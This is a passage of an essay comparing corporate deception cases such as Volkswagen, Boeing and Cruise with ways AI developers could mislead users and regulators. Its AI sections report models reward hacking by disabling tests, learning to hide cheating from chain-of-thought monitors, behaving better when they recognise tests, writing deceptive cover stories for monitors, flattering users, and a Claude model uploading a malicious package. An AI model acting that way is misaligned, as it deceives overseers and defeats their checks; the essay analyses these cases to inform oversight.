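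A week later the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One answered "unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates of any kind, and told NHTSA so. Cruise did not include the dragging until its third report, on November 3, after GM urged it to.

This report was the last easy chance to be candid with NHTSA, and on October 3 that would have taken one sentence. The agency already had the video, so the sentence would not have revealed anything new. The chance passed because the person writing the report didn't know what had happened, and the people who knew left the job to him. Some employees also told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form asked only about the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash".

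The same day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they could better detect people underneath or very close to them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that one accident did not justify this, given the fleet's overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Their decision may have been reasonable on safety grounds, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permit, says that Cruise had not told it about the dragging, so it could not make its own judgment. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting said they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV that they had not, and a forensic check was inconclusive. The DMV suspended the permit on October 24, after learning about the dragging from another agency.

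Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to deceive anyone, mainly because employees had tried to show regulators the full video and had sent it to NHTSA the same day. Vogt said he had received inconsistent reports of what had been shared. But in November 2024 the company admitted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and report on its compliance for three years, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case, citing the company's cooperation and the departure of the employees responsible. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report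 Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, promised "a firm commitment to transparency with our regulators", Courthouse News reports.

The admission was part of a bargain, and Quinn Emanuel's point about the video is a good one, since it makes little sense to hide something from an agency after sending it the footage. But people can hope a regulator won't notice something without planning to hide it forever. Quinn Emanuel found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. I think a fair reading of the record should take that relief into account without treating it as proof of a plan.

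### Hiding a fault compared with designing a cheat

Volkswagen's deception required engineers to write and update the software and managers to authorize it, and any of them could have refused. The conspiracy Boeing admitted to required only two people to withhold a fact, while everyone who built, tested and sold the plane could do their jobs honestly. Theranos was in between: laboratory staff had to modify the machines, but only the people dealing with investors and partners had to mislead anyone.

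A company can conceal a fault from regulators even when many of its employees know about it. Cruise filed two reports that left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees had been told about it. Employees who know about a fault can only prevent this if they also know what the company has told the regulator, and most of Cruise's employees had no reason to read the reports.

The two routes also leave different evidence. Volkswagen's cheat was in the cars, where Contag and colleagues could analyze it years later even if the company had destroyed documents. Examining MCAS could not have revealed what Boeing told the FAA. Investigators of a hidden fault depend on messages, and there may be plenty, because people discuss a fault openly before anyone thinks of hiding it, as in the Boeing pilots' chat. But people may never write down a decision to stay silent, or even make one explicitly,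 so it is easier to prove what they knew than what they intended. If the two pilots had talked in a corridor instead of typing, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against the company.

It is also easier for people who hide a fault to believe that they aren't lying. Volkswagen's engineers could hardly have thought their steering-wheel check had an honest purpose, but people at the other companies could usually point to something true. Nobody had told Boeing's pilots about the expansion at first, Theranos did have inventions to protect, and Cruise had sent NHTSA the whole video. These excuses are neutralizations, and they are probably more persuasive than most because they are partly true. A better test of deception is whether the other side would have decided differently if it had known what was hidden. Boeing's pilots withheld the expansion because they thought the FAA might have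 done so.

People who find a fault have an advantage over people who design a cheat because they have done nothing wrong when they find it. On November 15, 2016, Boeing's lead pilot could have called the FAA and explained an honest mistake. A week later, he would also have had to explain why he had asked the agency to delete the reference to MCAS.

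## How AI developers could take the same steps

AI developers could mislead people in most of the ways that carmakers and Boeing did. They could give evaluators something other than the product, train a model until it stops showing signs of a fault, release it despite a warning, or avoid finding out how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Several recent episodes at AI companies resemble these. But nobody has shown, in any of the cases described here, that the people who approved a release knew the product was deceptive or deliberately avoided finding out, though Meta's case comes closest.

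### A different model for the leaderboard

LMArena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers like to advertise. In April 2025 a model that Meta had submitted as "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" briefly ranked second, but as Ferrara recounts, Meta released a different model to the public as Llama 4 Maverick. A few days later LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its submission policy the way the site expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and revised its rules. The public version later ranked about 30 places lower.

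Ferrara compares Meta's submission to LMArena with Volkswagen's fraud, but it more closely resembles Daihatsu's modification of car doors for a crash test. Meta sent LMArena a different model from the one it released, so the public model didn't need to detect a test. Ferrara's formal conditions describe a single model that responds differently to two kinds of input, so they cover this case only if Meta's choice of which model to submit counts as part of the system.

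Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions of its models and that this one was optimized for conversation. It also denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Its launch announcement had credited the LMArena score to an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have learned that the tested model differed from the released one, but not by how much. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 launched, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit". LeCun had not run the Llama team, and by then he had left Meta to start his own AI company.

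Whoever submitted the experimental model must have known that it was not the one Meta was releasing. It is unclear whether they meant to mislead anyone. The label and the line in the announcement suggest they didn't, but LeCun's account suggests they did. It is also hard to say how much the ranking mattered to customers, since developers could download the public model for free and test it themselves.

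A gap between test scores and ordinary use is much weaker evidence. Google launched Gemini 4 with impressive scores in September 2026, and some people soon complained that it struggled with real work. Google stood by the model's performance, according to *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026). A defeat device could lead to such complaints, but so could a test that doesn't resemble customers' work. Someone would have to run a replay to tell which.

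### Grok's hidden instructions

A developer can also change a model's behavior without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation and users normally don't see. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval and that the company had removed it.

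In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization, violating its internal policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. That August, xAI issued its *Grok 4 model card* (2025), which includes a section on further transparency commitments.

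The February instruction fits the definition of deceptive system behavior well. Someone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation would have assumed that it was using whatever it could find, but someone had deliberately prevented that. Whether this was a knowing release depends on whether the employee acted alone, as xAI claims. Volkswagen's own plea contradicted a similar claim about its engineers, but a single employee could plausibly have changed a line in a prompt without help.

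Publishing the prompt helps only if the company publishes the one it uses. A company that wanted to hide a preference could also train it into the model, which would leave no instruction for users to extract.

### Training until the warning sign disappears

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it because models often write what they are about to do. A model that can't solve a programming task might write that it will disable the tests that check its work, and then do so. Developers call this reward hacking because the model earns the reward for a task without doing it.

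If developers penalize a model whenever it writes something like this, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by continuing to cheat without writing about it. Kovařík and colleagues mention an early case in which OpenAI penalized a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs while keeping the behavior.

Google described a similar result in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's full safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26%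 more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

To see what this could do to a safety report, suppose that the model cheated 1,000 times at the start, and that the 26% increase applies to the number of cheats. (Google measured signs of cheating, so this is a simplification.)

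| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A company that wanted a favorable result could have reported only that cheating-related language fell by 61%. If it detected cheating only by reading the model's reasoning, it could have reported that detected cheating fell by about 10%. Both statements would have been true, even though the model was cheating more and had become four times as likely to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Google instead published the unfavorable figures and offered them as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

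Some Wells Fargo employees deliberately suppressed a warning sign by replacing customers' phone numbers to defeat the bank's surveys. An AI developer could do the same by accident if it penalized alarming text in a model's reasoning. The resulting deception would be emergent, but the release would be knowing if the company learned what had happened and still sold the model, citing the lack of alarming text as evidence that it was safe. Google's run is not an example, since Google disclosed the result and did not release the model.

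The same accident has affected released models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw the reasoning of several of these models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. (CoT stands for chain of thought, and RL for reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses rewards.) OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

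Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's evidence and mostly agreed with it. But its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how a serious effect could have escaped notice. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down. That would be only 15 in every million training attempts, but the training is so extensive that the model might still learn never to mention the goal, while its score on OpenAI's general measure of monitoring stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed this sort of evidence.

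### Launching after testers object

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Nobody seems to have planned this. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

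Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI chose to launch the model rather than hold it back because of a few people's impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

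OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag flattery and were more concerned about tone and style. But in November 2025 the New York Times reported, citing employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. If that is right, whoever approved the launch could have had a fairly accurate description of the fault, though not a measurement of it.

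Flattery mostly misleads people about themselves. A user who shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and reads that it is brilliant is misled about the plan, but probably also comes to believe, falsely, that ChatGPT assessed it honestly. Because that second belief is about the product, the update arguably meets the definition of deceptive system behavior.

It is harder to call this a knowing release. Boeing's lead pilot had better information than OpenAI's testers, because he had seen that the FAA's description of MCAS was wrong. OpenAI also acted quickly once it had evidence from real use. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. If OpenAI had recognized the problem and kept the update because people were using ChatGPT more, that would have been a knowing release.

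The decision still has something in common with decisions at companies that did commit fraud. OpenAI relied on a number that looked good even though some employees doubted it. At the time, it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It has since promised to treat deception and other behavioral problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely.

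### Relying on tests that the model recognizes

A developer doesn't need to rig a test if its model already behaves better when it recognizes one. Ferrara cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues on how well models can tell tests from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Newer models are probably better at this. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam drew attention to models' growing ability to tell when people are watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

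Kovařík and colleagues use an invented coding assistant to show how much depends on this. Its developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would sometimes write insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned assistant did this in 1% of tasks, whether or not anyone was testing it, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

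An aligned assistant would pass every test. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code as often in tests as in real tasks, the developer could lower its estimate of the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 clean tests. But if a misaligned assistant recognized every test, it would pass them all too, and the chance of misalignment would still be 50%. It would then write about 100 insecure programs in its first 10,000 real tasks.

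The same arithmetic works for a model that recognizes only some tests. If a misaligned assistant recognized half of them and misbehaved in 1% of the others, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%, so a clean run would still be strong evidence of safety. If it recognized nine tests in ten, its chance of passing would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and the developer should still think there is a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned. A clean run remains fairly good evidence until the model recognizes most of the tests, so the developer needs to know how often the model recognizes them, not just that it sometimes does.

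A model does not always behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Anthropic reported that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The institute said no harm resulted. It later reran the scenario with newer Claude models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that they attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may just be better at spotting the test. A developer that wanted good news could assume they are safer and not investigate further.

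Even that would be willful blindness only if the people in charge thought the models were probably just recognizing the test and chose not to check. The evidence might be a cancelled experiment or an instruction not to write up a result. Some developers have instead raised the problem themselves. In its *Pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic asks whether deception could significantly distort its own picture of the model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A company that has published such a discussion would find it hard to claim later that it had never considered the possibility.

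### Races, investors and worried staff

Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without publishing the usual report on its safety tests, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google said that it had tested the model before release. Weeks later it published a six-page model card, which at least one expert criticized as too thin. According to Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a fuller report would accompany the final version.

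Nothing in this suggests that Google was hiding a fault. But a report published weeks after a release comes too late to help the first users decide whether to trust the product. AI developers racing to release a model could also leave too little time for safety testing, as Daihatsu did for its crash tests.

Investors can add to the pressure, even at a company that is doing well. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that after Anthropic's record stock-market debut in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not speed up the training and release of models until it was confident enough in their safety, and promised not to yield to business or political pressure. Going public also makes it riskier to mislead people, because shareholders can sue over false statements about a company's products.

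Outsiders mostly can't tell whether AI developers set revenue or release targets like Wells Fargo's "50/50 plans", so they have to rely on what employees are willing to say. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Researchers and employees told Axios, which published the article, that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

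An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

These employees described what they feared would happen, and the models they were worried about had not been released. If a company's staff know that a model writes cover stories, and the company releases it with a report that treats its written reasoning as reliable, accounts like these would make it hard to argue that nobody knew. But Mills describes an open debate about whether to release such models, or even train them. That doesn't fit target pressure well, since some of these employees evidently do question the goal, although they spoke to Axios anonymously.

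AI companies also have a justification for continuing that carmakers lacked. If someone is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it may be better for a careful company to lead than a reckless one. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they thought it put commercial growth above safety, has long made a version of this argument. Executives at both companies also warn that China could overtake the United States if American developers slow down.

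Employees could easily use this argument as a neutralization, specifically an appeal to a higher loyalty: "If we delay, someone worse gets there first." That doesn't make it wrong. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, which is what one would expect from someone who worries about falling behind less careful rivals but would like more time. (President Trump called such proposals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.)

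But the argument depends on the company being more careful than its competitors, and it no longer is if it conceals a fault to stay ahead. The argument might justify releasing a model with known risks, but not misleading people about them. It is also more convincing if the company can say in advance which test results would make it stop, since otherwise the same reasoning would support every release.

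### Disclosure and outside review

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of training accidents that outsiders would have struggled to discover. This is good evidence that these companies don't routinely conceal faults of this kind, though companies can only disclose the faults they find. The disclosures are weaker evidence about faults that would force a company to cancel a launch, because the company would lose much more by admitting them.

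Outside reviewers can help with this if the company gives them enough information. Redwood Research's reviewer could not evaluate some key claims in an early draft of OpenAI's report on its training accident because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then answered the most important questions, but it still did not say how much reinforcement learning it had used, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered this the most important remaining omission. The reviewer also judged that the report would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. Volkswagen's regulators should have been that suspicious of the company, although most readers of a report like OpenAI's don't need to be.

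A company can also be open about its failures and still get used to them. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its reward system in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error had also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood guessed that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error in the earlier models, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. It credited Anthropic for reporting the errors and noted that the company did not rely much on its models' written reasoning when arguing that they were safe.

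This looks more like the Challenger disaster than the Volkswagen emissions fraud. An AI developer could record each accident, conclude that it probably did little harm and carry on, as NASA did with its damaged O-rings. Eventually, the developer could be relying on a warning sign that no longer worked. Nobody would have lied, so it wouldn't be fraud, but customers could still end up with a deceptive product.

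### How a language model differs from an engine

Contag and colleagues could find Volkswagen's cheat by reading the company's code. With a language model, even the developer may be unable to identify which weights make it behave differently when tested, so investigators would have to rely more on replays and on what employees wrote to each other. System prompts are an exception. They are ordinary text, so a company's records should show who changed them and when.

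An AI team may also be much less certain than Volkswagen's engineers, who knew what their software did because they had written it. The team might think there is a 20% chance that its model behaves worse outside tests, while reasonable colleagues might say 5% or 50%. At 20%, the team does not believe that the model is probably deceptive, so releasing it would not be willful blindness. But if the company claims in its sales material that tests have shown the model to be safe, and leaves out the team's doubts about those tests, it gives customers a false picture of what it knows. The honest course is to publish those doubts along with the test scores.

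Volkswagen also had a fixed emissions limit to meet, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether a car met it. There is no comparable limit on how often a language model may mislead its users. LMArena's policy was a website's rule, and Google's promises to publish safety information were voluntary. A 2025 California law forbids large AI developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, but it doesn't set a standard for how honest a model has to be. A fraud case against an AI company would therefore probably depend on what the company had claimed, and a company that promised very little would be harder to prosecute.

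AI developers have one reason to be more honest than Volkswagen, which allegedly had no cheap repair to offer if it confessed. OpenAI replaced its flattering model in about a day. A developer that can withdraw a faulty model that easily has less to lose by admitting the fault, even after release. But it can also withdraw the model without explaining why, and outsiders may then be unable to test it. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick can still examine it, but ChatGPT's users could not keep a copy of the April update.

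## Who is prosecuted, and whether it deters

A company can be guilty because of what its employees did collectively, but to convict a person, prosecutors must prove what that person did and, in nearly all cases, knew. This difference largely determines who is prosecuted after a deceptive product is discovered.

### What prosecutors must prove

US prosecutors often charge business deception as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They must prove that the defendant took part in a scheme to get money or property by deception and intended to defraud, that the falsehood was material, and that someone used electronic communications to carry out the scheme. In the invented example, a model makes false claims in 2% of test conversations and 11% of real ones. A manager who has read the tester's memo and then emails a customer a brochure promising a 2% rate, hoping to win the sale, probably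 meets all four conditions.

Misleading a regulator is different because the regulator usually loses no money. The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a license is not property while the issuing state still holds it. Prosecutors can instead charge conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers agreements to obstruct a federal agency's work by deceit. They used this charge against Boeing. Lying to a federal agency about something material is also a crime, even if it is not under oath. Obstruction laws punish people who hide or falsify information to impede an official inquiry, so prosecutors can sometimes convict someone for a cover-up without proving who committed the original fraud.

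Courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court set two requirements. The person must believe a fact is highly likely to be true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancels the invented model's replay only to save money does not meet the second requirement, even if the decision is foolish.

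Under the narrow "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, senior people can be convicted without proof that they knew of the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. His fine was $250. The doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and medical devices, where a first offense is usually a misdemeanor but can still lead to jail. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg producer after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. No comparable federal law covers the executives of AI companies.

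### How divided knowledge protects senior people

Suppose the tester knows that the invented model's real error rate is 11%, but never sees the brochure. A marketing writer copies 2% from the official test results, and a vice president approves the launch after reading a one-page summary. The company has misled its customers, but none of the three both knew the real rate and told customers the false one. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed jurors to combine what different employees knew when deciding what the company knew, but prosecutors can't combine employees' knowledge this way to prove what an individual knew.

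Senior people benefit most from this because they mostly see summaries and other people write the documents. This can happen without anyone planning it. At Cruise, a paralegal who said he had not known about the dragging wrote the first crash report, and the lawyers who did know approved it without adding that detail. But an executive can also exploit the arrangement by making clear that bad news should not be put in writing, which discourages the kind of message prosecutors would need to prove that the executive suspected the truth.

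### The Volkswagen cases

James Liang had worked for Volkswagen since 1983. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, his job was to calibrate the defeat device so that it recognized the American tests. He attended some of the meetings where Volkswagen employees lied to regulators, and admitted helping to continue the lies after the road tests. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016. The Wall Street Journal's *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (2017) reports that his cooperation produced evidence that helped prosecutors charge others.

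Prosecutors asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine for Liang, but Judge Sean Cox imposed 40 months and $200,000. Liang's lawyer said that he "wasn't the mastermind" and had followed orders to keep his job and support his family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case*. Following a boss's orders is not a defense to fraud, though it can persuade a judge to be lenient. It evidently didn't persuade Cox to go below what prosecutors wanted.

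Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in Michigan, received seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine, the most his plea deal allowed. *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence* (Davies, 2017) reports that Schmidt learned of the software in 2015 and then conspired to hide it from regulators. Judge Cox told him, "You saw this as your opportunity to shine." Schmidt said he had made bad decisions and was sorry. His sentence was about twice as long as that of Liang, the engineer who had tuned the device, though Schmidt had joined the conspiracy years later. Liang's cooperation probably explains part of the difference.

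Both men were in the United States when prosecutors pursued them. The authorities arrested Schmidt at Miami airport before he could board a flight to Germany. By December 2017, eight people had been charged and five of them were still at large. Germany does not generally extradite its citizens to the US, so an employee's chance of going to an American prison depended partly on where the employee was.

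The German courts have been much slower. After a trial of almost four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025. Jens Hadler received the longest sentence, four and a half years. Another manager received two years and seven months, and the other two, including Heinz-Jakob Neusser, received suspended sentences. The verdicts were still under appeal in November 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*.

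Martin Winterkorn's trial opened in September 2024 and stopped after a few days because he had an accident. He told the court he was not criminally responsible. The court has since provisionally halted the trial because he is unfit to stand trial, and it may never resume. The most senior person convicted so far is Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Audi, who also sat on Volkswagen's management board. In 2023, under a deal with a Munich court, he admitted letting sales of cars with manipulated software continue after the scandal broke. He received a suspended sentence and had to pay €1.1 million.

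Two more trials were due to open in Braunschweig in November 2026, alongside two already running. The first originally involved eleven people, but prosecutors closed eight of those cases in return for payments. One of the eight, a former head of Volkswagen's American business, reportedly paid €48,500. German law allows this with the accused's consent, and it is not a finding of guilt. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports that the last trial opened on November 24 with six defendants, after the court closed a seventh case on conditions. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, more than 13 years after the scandal broke. German law presumes the defendants innocent unless a final judgment convicts them.

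Prosecutors accuse these six of knowing about the device and failing in their duty to stop the cars from being made and sold. A manager who gave no order and wrote no code can face this charge. Prosecutors must still prove that the manager knew, so the charge doesn't help much against an executive who received only a summary.

### Other companies

The table compares Liang's sentence with those of five executives and managers elsewhere.

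| Person | Result | Prosecutors sought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang, Volkswagen engineer | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy | 3 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 | Acquitted of wire fraud | – | – |
| Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief | Convicted of obstruction and concealing a felony | 15 months | 3 years' probation |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of Wells Fargo's retail division | Pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination | 1 year | 3 years' probation, including 6 months' home confinement |
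| Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos's founder | Convicted of defrauding investors | 15 years | 11 years 3 months |
| Ramesh Balwani, Theranos's president | Convicted of defrauding investors and patients | 15 years | 12 years 11 months |

Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX. They argued that by misleading the FAA he had cheated the airlines that bought the plane. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him, and jurors took less than two hours to acquit him. The judge had already dismissed two other charges, for fraud involving aircraft parts, because MCAS, as software, did not count as a part.

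Sullivan's case began in 2016, when hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. His lawyers argued that he had not hidden the breach from colleagues and that Uber's lawyers were responsible for deciding whether to disclose it. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2025. Prosecutors charged nobody above him at Uber.

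Tolstedt also agreed to pay a $17 million civil penalty and accepted a ban from the banking industry. John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, accepted a similar ban and a $17.5 million penalty, but prosecutors did not charge him with a crime. Senior executives at large companies can therefore lose their careers and millions of dollars without going to prison.

### Juniors, seniors and people who obeyed

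Whether someone goes to prison seems to depend at least as much on the size of the company as on the person's rank. Holmes ran Theranos and received a far longer sentence than Liang. Theranos was small enough that she dealt with investors herself, so prosecutors could show the jury what she had told them and what she knew at the time. At Volkswagen, Boeing and Wells Fargo, several layers of staff separated the chief executive from the false statements.

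In large companies, the people most exposed to prosecution are those who deal with regulators. Schmidt, Sullivan and Tolstedt were all convicted of keeping information from officials, and none of the convictions required proof that the defendant had started the original wrongdoing. Prosecutors can prove this kind of offense with evidence from a few meetings and documents, whereas a decision to build a deceptive product may be spread over hundreds of people and several years.

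An engineer who objects and then obeys gets little protection. The objection may even help prosecutors, since an email calling the software illegal is good evidence that the engineer knew it was. An engineer who passes the decision to a superior, as Volkswagen's engineers did over the steering-wheel check, is still responsible along with the superior.

Judges gave the engineer a longer sentence than prosecutors requested, and gave all four convicted executives in the table shorter sentences than prosecutors requested. These are a few famous cases with different judges and crimes, so they can't show that courts generally treat engineers more harshly, even though the difference looks unfair.

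### Does punishment deter?

Research on crime in general suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. The evidence on companies is thinner. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, found little evidence that punishment alone deters companies. Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and education, had the most consistent effect. Many of the underlying studies were weak, partly because regulators tend to inspect companies they already distrust, which can make inspections look ineffective. The review is therefore better evidence for using several measures at once than for the claim that prison doesn't work.

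Very few of those studies could test what happens when individuals face a realistic risk of prison, because they rarely do. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which US prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against companies. It found that prosecutors had charged individual employees or officers in only 104 (34%) of these cases, and that most of those people were not top executives.

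Garrett's figure can be combined with the estimate by Dyck and colleagues that about one corporate fraud in three comes to light. If both figures applied to the same frauds, the chance that anyone at all would face charges would be

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.34 \approx 0.11,$$

or about one in nine. This is only a rough illustration. Dyck and colleagues studied misleading statements to investors, whereas Garrett's cases include bribery and other crimes, and not every fraud that comes to light leads to a settlement. The chance for any particular employee would be lower still. An engineer who believed that no existing test could find the cheat, as Volkswagen's apparently did, would put it close to zero.

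People who commit corporate fraud risk losing their jobs as well as being charged. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues (2008) followed 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for misreporting company finances, and found that 93% lost their jobs. The study covers only people the authorities had already caught and named.

Matthew Johnson's more recent *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) suggests that publicity can deter other companies. The US workplace safety regulator had a policy of issuing a press release only when a company's fine exceeded a set amount. Johnson compared what happened around companies just above and just below that amount. These companies had presumably behaved about equally badly, so the comparison isolates the effect of the publicity. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Johnson estimated that the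 regulator would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect. Publicity may do less against deceptive products, because an inspector can see an unguarded machine much more easily than a hidden fault in software.

Whether punishment deters people also depends on how much pressure they are under to cheat. Wells Fargo employees could be fired for faking sales, but they also feared being fired for missing their targets.

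### Changes in US policy

Since 2015 the Justice Department has repeatedly changed how much companies must reveal about individual wrongdoers to earn credit for cooperating. Under a policy it revised in May 2025, a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates and fixes the problem can avoid prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances. The department said prosecuting individuals was its first priority. In March 2026 it adopted a similar policy for nearly all corporate criminal cases.

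This could lead to more prosecutions of individuals, since a company now has a strong reason to hand over evidence about its staff. It also lets the company's leaders choose which evidence to look for first, and they would be more comfortable blaming individual engineers than examining who set the deadline.

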